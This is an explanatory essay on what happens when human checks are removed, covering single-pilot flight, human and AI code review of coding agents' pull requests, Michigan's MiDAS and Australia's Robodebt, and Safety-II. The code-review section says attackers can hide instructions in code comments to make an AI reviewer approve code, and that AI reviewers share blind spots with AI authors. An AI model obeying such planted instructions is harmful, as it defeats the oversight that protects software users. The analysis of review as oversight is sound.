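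A possible compromise is to move the second pilot to the ground, where one operator could supervise several flights and help whichever needed it. If an operator looks after five flights and each needs help 1 percent of the time, then when one flight needs help, there is about a 4 percent chance that at least one of the others does too. This assumes the flights get into trouble independently. A storm or a closed airport could affect all five at once. Giving every flight its own operator would avoid this problem, but Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck saw no benefit over putting that person on board. Either ground arrangement would also need a secure and reliable data link.

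### Where the rules stand in late 2026

EASA opened a formal rulemaking task on solo cruise in December 2023. It had once considered allowing limited solo flying as early as 2027. Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* reports that EASA then postponed the decision, and after the study appeared it stopped working towards rules for smaller crews. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety* (2026) lists the study as completed and the rulemaking task as on hold. The task's new subject is the safe use of advanced cockpit technology, or "smart cockpits".

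Manufacturers may slow down too. Dubois suggests in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that without regulators' support, Airbus's DragonFly automation project may remain at the research stage for some years. The American regulator has tightened its rules for some much smaller aircraft. Htin (2026) reports in *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft* that since 29 September 2026, several Cessna Citation business jets certified for two pilots can no longer fly with one under an exemption.

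EASA is still interested in smart cockpits, which would reduce pilots' workload, monitor their alertness and detect incapacitation. It wants proof that new cockpit technology improves safety on normal two-pilot flights before it considers smaller crews again. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* describes the agency's separate work on rules for artificial intelligence, including systems that help pilots make decisions.

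This lets engineers test new equipment while the old check is still in place, but it also makes the results harder to interpret. If an alertness monitor misses that one pilot has dozed off, the other will probably wake him and the flight will land safely. The safe landing would then make the monitor look more reliable than it is, just as Ben the payments clerk seemed careful while his colleagues caught his mistakes. To learn how the monitor would perform with one pilot, airlines would have to record who or what detected each problem first, including problems only the second pilot noticed.

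## Code review before and after AI coding agents

In *code review*, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to software before the team accepts it. Many developers propose changes on websites such as GitHub, which store the reviewers' comments. These comments are something like the record that airlines would need to test a cockpit monitor. AI agents now write many of the changes, so researchers can compare code review before and after the agents arrived.

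### One change, from proposal to release

Maya, a hypothetical programmer, works for an online shop that promises free delivery on orders of €50 or more. Customers complain that the shop charges them for delivery on orders of exactly €50. Maya edits three lines of the program and opens a *pull request*, a request to review her change and merge it into the program. It shows the old lines beside the new ones, with her description of what she changed and why.

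A server then runs the automated tests. Each test gives the program an input, such as a €60 order, and compares the result with an answer a programmer wrote in advance. Maya's change passes them all, but nobody has written a test for customers who pay with a voucher, so the tests cannot reveal a mistake there.

The next morning her colleague Tom reads the change and leaves two comments. He suggests a clearer name for a variable and asks what happens when a voucher reduces a €55 order to €45. Maya realises that her code uses the price before the voucher, so she corrects it and adds a test. The tests run again, Tom approves, and Maya *merges* the change, which makes it part of the shop's program. If it causes trouble later, someone can *revert* it by restoring the old lines.

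Only Tom's second comment caught an error, though the first may save the next programmer some confusion. Tom did not write the code and may know more about vouchers than Maya does, which makes his check fairly independent. But he read her description before the code, which partly primed him. Waiting until morning also helped, because a change can't harm customers before it reaches them.

### What review caught among human programmers

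Martin Monperrus's *The End of Code Review* traces formal code review to Michael Fagan of IBM, who in 1976 proposed a procedure that ran from planning through inspection and rework to a follow-up. Most teams later adopted a lighter version in which one or two colleagues read a small change when they have time. Bacchelli and Bird (2013) studied this version at Microsoft, and Sadowski and colleagues (2018) studied it at Google. Teams hoped it would find defects, keep the style consistent, spread knowledge and let everyone know how the program was changing.

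Finding defects was a main reason for reviewing code, but Monperrus reports that Bacchelli and Bird's study at Microsoft found more comments about style, small improvements and the code's purpose than about defects. Monperrus takes *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka and colleagues, 2015), also from Microsoft, to mean that reviewers rarely find deep logic errors.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of what share of code review discussions report real bugs. The researchers searched the history of about a hundred popular open-source projects for bugs that reviewers had caught and the code's authors had then fixed. They first discarded comments that were very short, came from bots or were rejected. An AI model then sorted a sample of 8,639 of the remaining discussions and classified 865, or one in ten, as reports of real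 bugs. The others concerned matters such as style, naming and tests, or raised a worry that the code's author resolved or declined to act on.

A reviewer who finds one bug in every ten comments may still be doing valuable work. To judge how well review catches bugs, we would also need to know how many bugs reviewers missed. McIntosh and colleagues (2014) studied this indirectly and found that more review was associated with fewer defects after release in the software projects Qt, VTK and ITK. Monperrus points out that disciplined teams might both review more and make fewer mistakes, so the correlation doesn't show how much review itself reduced defects.

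### How coding agents strain the check

A *coding agent* is an AI agent that reads and edits files, runs tests and can open a pull request. If Maya asks one to fix the delivery charge, she may have a finished pull request within minutes.

Tom then has more code to review. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites a study of 806 open-source projects that adopted the coding agent Cursor. The number of lines added rose by 281 percent in the first month, though the increase faded after two months. One developer on a different project needed only three days with an agent to match the number of pull requests they had opened over three years without one.

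Shen and colleagues also repeat a widely quoted figure that review time per pull request rose by 91 percent in teams that used AI heavily. Faros AI, a vendor of software for measuring engineering teams, published the figure based on the usage records of more than 10,000 developers. Teams that adopt AI heavily may differ from other teams in ways that affect review.

The remaining errors are also harder to see. An agent can run the tests and keep editing until its code passes, so the errors that reach Tom tend to be ones the tests cannot detect. Shen and colleagues compared the results of agent-written patches (sets of edits) on the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming tasks, with their results on a stronger set of tests that other researchers had written for the same tasks. Of 14,446 patches that passed the original tests, 18.6 percent failed the stronger ones.

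Maya may also know less about the change if an agent wrote it. Writing the code would have made her decide whether to use the price before or after the voucher, so she could explain her choice when Tom asked. With an agent's code, she may have to read it for the first time to answer him, or pass his question to the agent.

Maya can now check the agent's work before Tom does, which could make review stronger, but hers is often the only check. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that, in the public GitHub projects it analysed, 40.1 percent of agent-written pull requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5 percent.

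When contributors use AI, those unfamiliar with a project may get less scrutiny than core members, though they probably need more. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that reviewers approved AI-assisted changes faster and with less scrutiny when they came from people who owned little of the project's code than when they came from core members, who owned much of it. The pattern was reversed for changes written without AI.

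### How many agent changes nobody reviews

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examines 33,596 pull requests by coding agents from the AIDev dataset, all in projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. Sixty-one percent had no recorded review, 23 percent had been reviewed only by AI tools, and at least one person took part in reviewing the other 16 percent.

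Human-written changes often get no review too. Duma and colleagues also compared agent-written and human-written pull requests within the same projects.

| | Written by an agent | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| With any recorded review | 71% | 65% |
| With at least one human reviewer | 30% | 31% |
| Reviewed only by people, as a share of those with a review | 8% | 25% |
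| Human comments that give instructions to an AI agent | 26% | 2% |

In these projects, people took part in reviewing agents' changes about as often as their colleagues' changes. In the remaining projects, about 74 percent of agent-written pull requests (17,840 of 23,980) had no recorded review. The comparison includes no human-written changes from those projects, so we can't tell whether their teams treated agents differently or reviewed few changes of any kind.

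The content of people's reviews differed more. In about a quarter of their comments on agents' changes, people told an agent to do something, such as fix a failed test. Someone may give such an instruction after reading the code closely or after seeing only that a test has failed.

The 61 percent figure has other limits. A maintainer who reads a change and merges it without a comment leaves no review for the researchers to count. The sample also includes pull requests that nobody merged, where a missing review did no harm. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), 21,799 of the 33,596 pull requests came from OpenAI's Codex and only 459 from Anthropic's Claude Code. The figure therefore mostly describes how people used Codex.

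The share of merged agent-written pull requests that no human had reviewed may have fallen since mid-2025. Agarwal and colleagues found that it was more than half then, but by early 2026 it was close to the 14 percent usual for human-written ones. Perhaps people who had merged agents' work unchecked learned to be more careful.

However, Agarwal and colleagues warn that such results can reverse under equally reasonable definitions. Agents' changes get more independent review than human ones if the developer who invoked the agent counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author. Another team they cite found the opposite trend over time, with individual reviewers commenting less and approving more as they got used to agents.

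*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI research and development projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, so a small number of very productive people probably caused most of it.

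Contributors who submit many changes have a large effect on how much code goes in without review. In a hypothetical project, 95 contributors each submit 10 changes, and colleagues review 80 percent of them. Another five each submit 200, and colleagues review 30 percent. The average contributor has a review rate of 77.5 percent, but nearly half of all the changes go in without review.

The real figures are similar for the most automated contributors, whom the same analysis calls "fleet operators". Colleagues reviewed less than 30 percent of their pull requests. But the rate was only about 50 percent in early 2024, before these tools were in use, so colleagues were already reviewing fleet operators less than other contributors.

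### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about a single organisation. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at an anonymous, mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

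By April 2026 the average active developer opened 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90 percent of them to AI. AI may not have caused all of the increase. In a comparison of developers before and after they started using AI, the main estimate was that it multiplied output by 1.46. Some stricter methods gave smaller increases.

The company as a whole had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61. People reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, and left written comments on 21 percent, down from 39 percent. AI tools reviewed 84 percent, up from about 19 percent.

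People seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number approved without a comment roughly doubled. It seems unlikely that reviewers with twice the work read everything as carefully as before, though some of the approvals without comments may have followed careful reading.

The slowest tenth of changes took longer and longer to merge during 2025, as expected when more work arrives than reviewers can handle. Delays fell in early 2026, but mostly because more changes skipped detailed human review. Among changes that still received detailed human review, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to merge, compared with about 63 hours before the rise in volume. Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, which gave developers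 an official way to avoid waiting for human reviewers.

At this company, AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. That is much less than Faros AI's 91 percent, though the two figures measure different things.

### What a flat revert rate can show

Less human review did not lead to an obvious rise in failures. The company still merged most of its pull requests (85 percent, down from 91), and the share that reverted an earlier change fell slightly.

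An error leads to a revert only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change, and restores the old version instead of writing a new fix. Suppose 1,000 merged changes contain 20 serious errors, and people notice half of them and revert half of those they notice. That makes five reverts. If errors double to 40 but people notice only a quarter, and still revert half of those, there are still five reverts. People may well notice a smaller share of the errors when fewer people have read the code.

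The number of reverts can also grow while their share of pull requests stays flat or falls. Each developer's monthly reverts rose 1.4 times while all pull requests rose 1.8 times, according to estimates by He and colleagues. The total matters to customers if each revert means a broken checkout page.

Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times. They may have repaired old errors that nobody had had time to fix, or new ones that AI had introduced. He et al. looked for signs of new errors. Within a week of merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code base than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they seem to have been busier in general. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison misses fixes by other developers and errors that take months to appear.

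The revert rate is good evidence against a sudden jump in failures obvious enough that someone restores the old version within hours. He et al. claim little more than this, and say they cannot rule out a loss of quality.

It also can't show what happens without any check, because AI review replaced much of the human review. The AI reviewers may have caught as many serious errors as overworked colleagues had. Or those colleagues may never have caught many, in which case the company lost little when they reviewed less code.

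### The case for ending human review

Monperrus thinks companies should stop requiring people to review routine changes. The first of his three claims is that agents can meet every goal of code review at lower cost. He says an agent can read the whole file, its history and the documentation, run the tests and propose a correction, and that it works equally well at any hour.

His second claim is that letting agents write code while people review it is a dead end. Reviewers can't easily see a subtle error in hundreds of plausible lines, so they approve code because it looks right and passes the tests. The queue of code awaiting review also grows as agents get faster. His third claim is that mandatory human review is no longer worth the time for routine changes, since each human reviewer catches fewer additional errors as AI reviewers improve but takes as long as before.

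He proposes that an independent agent, rather than a person, check the first agent's work. People would see a summary and step in when the agents were unsure or the risk was high. He would keep human approval for new designs, code that regulators oversee, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen.

The second claim fits the company's evidence fairly well, since silent approvals doubled when the amount of work doubled. The pattern also resembles the one in the Sydney hospital, where nearly all double-checks were primed and double-checking had no measurable effect on error rates. But evidence that hurried human checks fail does not show that AI checks work.

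The first claim needs that evidence, and here Monperrus relies heavily on agents' skill at writing code. He notes that the best agents solved more than 70 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified by late 2025. However, the benchmark's tests missed errors in nearly a fifth of the patches they passed. He also cites studies in which AI review comments were about as good as those of trained people, but he lists a controlled comparison of how many defects each finds as future work.

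He also calls agents' reviews instantaneous and deterministic. The best AI reviewer that Yang and colleagues tested cost $2.97 and took about ten minutes per change. That is far faster than a colleague who replies the next day. An AI reviewer may also reach a different verdict if it reviews the same change again. Shen and colleagues cite research in which repeated runs of the same AI judge disagreed.

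AI review also brings a risk that human review does not, because an attacker can hide instructions in a code comment or name that may induce an AI reviewer to approve the code. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has fully solved this problem. He also accepts that two models from the same family might share blind spots, and leaves the question of how often they do to future research.

### Does an AI reviewer miss what an AI author missed?

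*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer will often miss a coding agent's mistakes if it has only the code to go on. Without a separate statement of what the program should do, the reviewer can only compare the code with itself. Two models from the same family have learned from similar data, so they should also tend to make the same errors. If a coding agent assumes that a shop ignores vouchers when it calculates delivery charges, a second copy of the agent may find that assumption reasonable.

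Experiments suggest that the dependence is real but far from complete. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports a test with 89 pieces of AI-written code, each mathematically proven to be insecure. The researchers asked the model that had written each piece to review it for security, and the models recognised 70 of the 89 as insecure.

That is 79 percent, the same share of technicians' errors that the hospital pharmacist caught. But the pharmacist had to find the errors among more than 100,000 correct doses. The models were told what kind of flaw to look for, and every piece of code had one, so a model that called everything insecure would have scored 100 percent.

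In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how review affected correct code. They gave 116 programming contest problems to two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5. Each model then reviewed its own solutions and the other's, and rewrote any it judged wrong. Neither could run the code during the review.

| Author | Reviewer | Correct before | Fixed | Broken | Correct after |
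|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Codex | 83 | 21 | 6 | 98 |
| Codex | Claude | 83 | 26 | 5 | 104 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 3 | 3 | 106 |
| Claude | Codex | 106 | 3 | 13 | 96 |

Codex repaired 21 of its own 33 failures, so a model can catch its own mistakes. Claude repaired 26 of the same 33, perhaps because it misses different kinds of mistakes or because it is better at programming. Claude failed only ten problems, and each reviewer repaired three of those. Some repairs may have been luck, since a second attempt at a hard problem sometimes succeeds.

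The last row shows the harm a weaker reviewer can do. Codex broke 13 of Claude's correct solutions and repaired only three wrong ones. A human reviewer who wrongly doubts a change usually asks the author about it, which takes some time, but in this experiment the reviewer's version replaced the author's.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews on 30 pieces of code and technical writing with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote the originals found 43 percent of the errors. One review by that model and one by a different model found 57 percent. But this mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest of the other models, so the gain might reflect the second model's ability more than its independence.

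The study was small, and Song had to exclude some records of uncertain origin. Planted errors also differ from those a model makes, so the experiment measures how much two reviewers overlap but not whether a reviewer overlooks the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

Using a model from another company may not remove the dependence between models' errors. Song cites a study by Kim and colleagues (2025) of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors, so the dependence could get worse as models improve, even as they make fewer errors.

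The experiment by Shen and colleagues comes closest to the problem a reviewer faces. It used 90 agent-written patches for Django, a program for building websites. Sixty failed the stronger tests, but the researchers rechecked every label against written rules and counted 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct. Three Claude 5.5 models then reviewed each patch at three levels of effort, and could run their own tests. Across all nine combinations, the models rejected 41 percent of the wrong patches and 9 percent of the correct ones.

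More effort helped, but the best combination still accepted 45 percent of the wrong patches. Shen and colleagues found that about 17 percent of the Django patches that pass the ordinary tests fail the stronger ones. At these rates, that combination would accept about 75 wrong patches if it reviewed 1,000 that had passed the ordinary tests.

This may be too pessimistic, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the task description may not have required what the stronger test checks, so a reviewer could reasonably accept them. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes an AI review tool, but that gives them no obvious reason to make AI reviewers look weak.

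Yang and colleagues got much better results when they tested AI reviewers on a different set of errors, 1,000 real bugs from open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the code was merged, and people found the other half later. The best AI reviewer caught 80 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64 percent of those found later, or 72 percent overall. Five months earlier, the best score had been 48 percent.

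The AI reviewer found most of the bugs that people had missed, but it also missed a fifth of those that people had caught. Its lower score on the bugs people had missed suggests some dependence between human and AI reviewers, unless those bugs were harder for everyone. The results don't establish that AI is the better reviewer, because the researchers built the set so that people had caught exactly half of the bugs.

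The test has other limits. The changes date from 2015 to 2026, so many of the bugs are human errors from before agents were in wide use. The test also counted the bugs an AI reviewer found but not its false alarms. AI reviewers performed as much as 25.5 percent worse on a large company's private code, where more of the bugs depended on knowledge of the wider project.

Together, the people and the best AI reviewer caught 82 percent of the bugs, 10 percentage points more than the AI alone. If 1,000 changes contain 50 bugs, adding a human reviewer would catch about five more of them. At half an hour per change, that is 100 hours of work for each extra bug caught. Few online shops would spend that much time to avoid a wrong delivery charge, but a maker of infusion pump software might.

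Even the count of five extra bugs is right only if people and AI find the same things working together as they do separately. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which expert programmers reviewed code with the help of AI-written reviews. The programmers found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. The AI's comments had redirected their attention. Tom might likewise work through a list of five AI findings and never think to ask about the voucher.

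## Two benefit systems that removed the human check

Software teams seldom reread old changes that nobody reviewed, so they don't know how many errors went through. A state agency in Michigan, however, re-examined almost 63,000 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015, when it let a computer system called MiDAS decide whether unemployed people had obtained benefits by fraud. Its staff had previously made those decisions. Australia took officials out of a similar task in 2015, in a scheme now called Robodebt, and a Royal Commission (a formal public inquiry) reported on the results in 2023.

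### How a case moved through MiDAS

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the procedure in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a lawsuit by five people the agency had accused. In another ruling in the same case, the court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS followed if-then rules, or "logic trees", that the agency had supplied.

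To find fraud under Michigan law, the agency had to establish that it had overpaid someone and that the person had misled it on purpose. MiDAS looked for overpayments by comparing the benefits people had received with the wages their employers reported each quarter. The agency asked employers to list the wages week by week. If an employer didn't, MiDAS divided the quarter's total equally among its 13 weeks.

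Suppose a man earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, loses his job and claims benefits for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter. His employer reports $6,500 for the quarter. Spread over 13 weeks, that is $500 a week, so he seems to have worked during the eight weeks when he earned nothing. One of the five plaintiffs, Khadija Cole, received a notice that she had earned $733.45 every week from early April to late June 2014.

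When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether she had intentionally provided false information and why she believed she was entitled to benefits. The second question had eight answers to choose from. MiDAS recorded intentional fraud if she ticked "I needed the money", even if she had denied intending to deceive, or if she did not reply within 10 days (14 by post).

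Many people did not know they needed to reply. MiDAS searched six years of old claims, so it wrote to people who had long since stopped receiving benefits. Some had moved, and it kept sending letters to their old addresses even after earlier ones had been returned. Those who had chosen email got a message telling them to check their online account, but it did not mention fraud.

MiDAS usually made its decisions at night and then sent the notices. The penalty was twice the overpayment for amounts under $500 and four times the overpayment for amounts of $500 or more. For the 13 weeks, Cole owed $4,706 plus a penalty of $18,824. A claimant had 30 days to appeal. After that, the system issued a demand for payment and could take the claimant's tax refunds, and the agency could take part of their wages.

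Staff could carry out any of these steps except generating the questionnaire, but when they decided a case themselves, they used the same logic trees.

### Months in which nobody read the file

MiDAS made decisions quickly but collected money slowly. *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), a Michigan Supreme Court ruling, describes a man whom the agency told in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested in time and sent in his information. The agency forwarded his protest to the state's hearing office, which sent it back. In June 2015, more than six months after the accusation, the agency took his tax refund. When it finally reviewed his information, it concluded that he had been entitled to his benefits, and in September it declared the accusation void.

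There was plenty of time to stop this error, and the accused man had pointed it out. But the agency did not read his information before it collected the money.

Some claimants had weaker cases. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit noted that the agency had sent each of the four remaining plaintiffs notices explaining how to appeal, and that they lost no money until months or years later. Someone had logged in to Cole's account frequently, although she maintained that she never saw a notice. Still, the lower court found that many other claimants learned of their debts only after the appeal deadline because of notification errors.

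The agency could return the money it had taken, but this was slow too. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) reports that claimants waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement.

### With and without an investigator

News reports often give MiDAS an error rate of 93 percent, a figure that comes from an early, partial review. According to Michigan Building Trades (2017), the state had reviewed 22,427 cases by then and found no fraud in 20,965 of them. The agency published the full results in August 2017 in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

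| | Decided by the computer program | Referred to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Findings reversed | 85% | 44% |

So the final figure for the computer is 85 percent, about twice the rate for cases in which an investigator took part. In most of the reversed cases, the agency says, the claimant had been overpaid and did owe money, but had not meant to deceive anyone. MiDAS was much worse at judging intent than at finding overpayments, which is unsurprising because its only way of assessing intent was a questionnaire.

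The investigators did not necessarily halve the error rate, because the two groups may have contained different cases. The reviewers reversed every finding that rested only on a claimant's failure to reply, and federal monitors had found that most of the intentional fraud cases they examined were of this kind. If the computer mostly decided the cases of claimants who did not reply, while investigators handled those who did, the computer's findings would be reversed more often even if the investigators prevented no errors.

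By May 2017, partway through the review, the agency had reread 14,454 cases with some staff involvement and reversed 47.5 percent of them, according to *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Seventy-two percent of the reversals were because the agency had averaged wages over a quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor later disallowed. The agency therefore reversed about 34 percent of the cases it reviewed because of averaging and about 13 percent for other reasons.

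Suppose reviewers reversed every finding based on silence or averaged wages, and 15 percent of all other findings, whether an investigator or the computer had made them. If 34 percent of the investigators' findings and 82 percent of the computer's were based on silence or averaged wages, reviewers would reverse 44 percent of the investigators' findings and 85 percent of the computer's. These match the actual reversal rates, even though the investigators in this example are no better than the computer.

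But the comparison could also leave out most of what investigators did, because the agency reviewed only cases that ended in a finding of fraud. Cases in which an investigator cleared the claimant count toward neither error rate. If 850 of every 1,000 people whom MiDAS suspected were innocent of fraud, a computer that accused all 1,000 would be wrong 85 percent of the time. An investigator who accused the 150 guilty people and 118 of the innocent ones would be wrong 44 percent of the time, yet would have prevented 86 percent of the false accusations. The published rates are compatible with this example, but also with investigators who prevented no false accusations. To tell which is closer to the truth, we would need to know how many people the investigators cleared.

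The boundary between the groups is also unclear. The agency once estimated that only about 14.8 percent of its fraud findings might have come from what the claimants' lawyers called auto-adjudication, although 64 percent of the reviewed findings (40,195 of 62,784) were attributed to the computer. In one plaintiff's case, an employee typed in his old answers and the computer closed the file about four hours later, but a different employee swore that she had decided the case herself.

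### Why people did so badly

Fraud findings that an investigator had handled were still wrong 44 percent of the time, a terrible error rate for an accusation that could cost someone five times the money in dispute.

The shared logic trees probably explain much of this. An employee who applies the same rule as the computer to the same data will reach the same answer, which in THERP's terms is close to complete dependence. To find out that a claimant had not worked in a particular week, somebody had to ask the employer for the weekly figures, and employers often didn't supply them.

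Staff had also been under pressure to accuse more people. CSG, a consulting company that advised the agency on MiDAS, wanted to reverse a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they considered a fraud finding too harsh on claimants. That reluctance may have let some cheats escape, but it also protected people who had made an honest mistake.

CSG proposed that MiDAS recommend a decision and an examiner review it, rather than let the computer decide alone. The examiner would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the recommendation but not to agree with it, which would have made it easier to accuse someone than to clear them.

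### What Australian officers had done

Australia's Department of Human Services had long compared the income that welfare recipients declared with what their employers reported to the tax office. A mismatch was only a reason to look further. Each year, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the files that seemed most likely to involve an overpayment. According to passages from the Royal Commission's report reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, officers contacted the recipient, examined the file and used legal powers to get information from employers before deciding whether there was a debt.

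Under Robodebt, the department treated the tax data as sufficient even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it. It sent recipients an income figure and left them to prove it wrong. If they didn't, the system automatically raised a debt, sometimes with a 10 percent penalty. Some of the debts went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so people had to find payslips from several years earlier.

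The scheme relied heavily on averaging, as MiDAS did, but often over a longer period. Suppose a student receives benefits from July to December and earns nothing in that time. In January she stops claiming and starts a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight, and by the end of June she has earned $26,000. Averaged over the whole year, this is $1,000 a fortnight, so she seems to have hidden $1,000 in every fortnight that she was on benefits. Averaging over quarters or phoning her employer would have shown that she had no earnings to report while on benefits.

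Officers had used averaging before Robodebt, but they had also made enquiries, which gave them a chance to notice that the average was misleading.

### From twenty thousand a year to twenty thousand a week

In the weeks before Christmas 2016, the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the Australian legal magazine LSJ. That was roughly fifty times the old rate of reviews, though not every notice led to a debt.

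The old process had limited the number of errors because officers were slow. If they were wrong in one case out of ten, they could make about 2,000 mistakes a year. At 20,000 cases a week, the same error rate produces that many every week. The error rate probably rose as well, because officers had picked the most suspicious files, and a department that contacts fifty times as many people will reach many more whose records merely look odd.

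Something similar may have happened in Michigan. Michigan Public (2015) reported a professor's complaint to the Department of Labor that MiDAS produced far more fraud findings per case than staff once had. It could send someone five or six notices about the same claim, and then a fraud notice for each.

Mortgage Business, a trade publication, reports that Robodebt raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019.

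Robodebt faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's banking and insurance regulator. About two-thirds of the scheme's life therefore came after the criticism. In the toy model of delay, detecting the error took at most a year and a half, and responding to it took nearly three years.

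During those years, several oversight agencies held inquiries, and a tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual appeals, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. A person who won an appeal could escape a debt, but the department kept averaging other people's incomes. Knight Capital's staff had 45 minutes to find the fault in their trading system, while the Australian government had years to fix a fault that others had told it about.

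### How much the missing officer mattered

Besides removing the officers, Robodebt relied on a flawed calculation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that averaging, as the scheme used it, did not give accurate results or comply with the law on calculating income. Officers told to average incomes without asking questions would have raised the same unlawful debts, but more slowly. The Michigan cases support this, since staff there often took part in a decision and still accused people on the basis of averaged wages.

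A lawful automated scheme might have worked acceptably without officers. If a computer had collected each recipient's actual pay for each fortnight, it could have done the most useful part of the officer's job, getting information that the tax records did not contain. It would still have needed somewhere to send difficult cases, such as when an employer had closed or a payslip was wrong.

The officers might also have given an earlier warning. An officer who phoned employers every day and kept hearing that the average was wrong might have told her manager that the method didn't work. But the manager might not have listened, since the government carried on long after tribunals had said the same thing.

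I think the two cases are good evidence that a bad rule does far more damage when nobody has to make enquiries before it takes effect. The effect on volume is the most certain, since it doesn't depend on officers being especially accurate. The cases are much weaker evidence about how many errors an ordinary official catches. Neither the Michigan review nor the published totals for Robodebt include an error rate for the years when officials still did the work, so we can't compare the 85 percent with an earlier rate.

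Since August 2015, Michigan has allowed only trained staff to decide fraud cases. It later passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. The law addresses the problem more directly than the staffing rule, because an investigator who has seen only the discrepancy has little to add.

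## Safety-I and Safety-II on what produces safe outcomes

Michigan's investigators may have made so many wrong fraud findings because they were careless or because they had to apply bad rules. James Reason, who proposed the Swiss cheese model, contrasted these two kinds of explanation in 2000. According to *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)*, the *person approach* blames individuals for inattention, forgetfulness or carelessness, while the *system approach* looks at working conditions and the defences that could stop an error or limit its harm.

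Blaming a person is often more satisfying than blaming an organisation, but it can leave the cause of the error in place. If a nurse picks up the wrong drug because two bottles have nearly identical labels, dismissing her does not change the labels. Reason started from the premise that, even in the best organisations, "humans are fallible and errors are to be expected" (quoted in *It is time to talk about people*).

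Reason moved much of the blame for accidents from people to systems. Other researchers have since argued that people also deserve more of the credit when nothing goes wrong. If they are right, some of the safety that organisations attribute to their procedures comes from people who adjust or go beyond them.

### Two definitions of safety

Two position papers, both titled *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, define *Safety-I* as a state in which as few things as possible go wrong, and *Safety-II* as one in which as many things as possible go right. EUROCONTROL published the first in 2013 for European air traffic control, and in 2015 Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite published a version for hospitals.

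| | Safety-I | Safety-II |
|---|---|---|
| Why accidents happen | Something failed or malfunctioned | Ordinary adjustments combined in an unexpected way |
| What an investigator looks for | The causes of the failure | How the work usually succeeds, and then why it didn't |
| How managers see people | Mainly as a hazard | As a resource that adapts to changing conditions |

If every event goes either right or wrong, the two definitions set the same target, because 9,999 successes in 10,000 events means one failure. In practice, an organisation using Safety-I studies the one failure, while Hollnagel and his colleagues want it to study some of the 9,999 successes too. Under Safety-I, an organisation with no failures has nothing to study and cannot easily show that its safety work is worth the money.

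They expect that people often depart from their instructions. *Work-as-imagined* is the work that managers and designers expect, and *work-as-done* is what people actually do. In the Sydney children's hospital, for example, nurses were supposed to do independent double-checks under the policy, but they nearly always did primed ones.

*Performance variability* is the variation in work that results when people adjust to the time, staff and information they have. *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare* (Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues, 2022) describes an emergency department whose written procedures assume it has enough capacity. When too many patients arrive, doctors order tests early, see other patients while they wait for the results, and decide who can wait.

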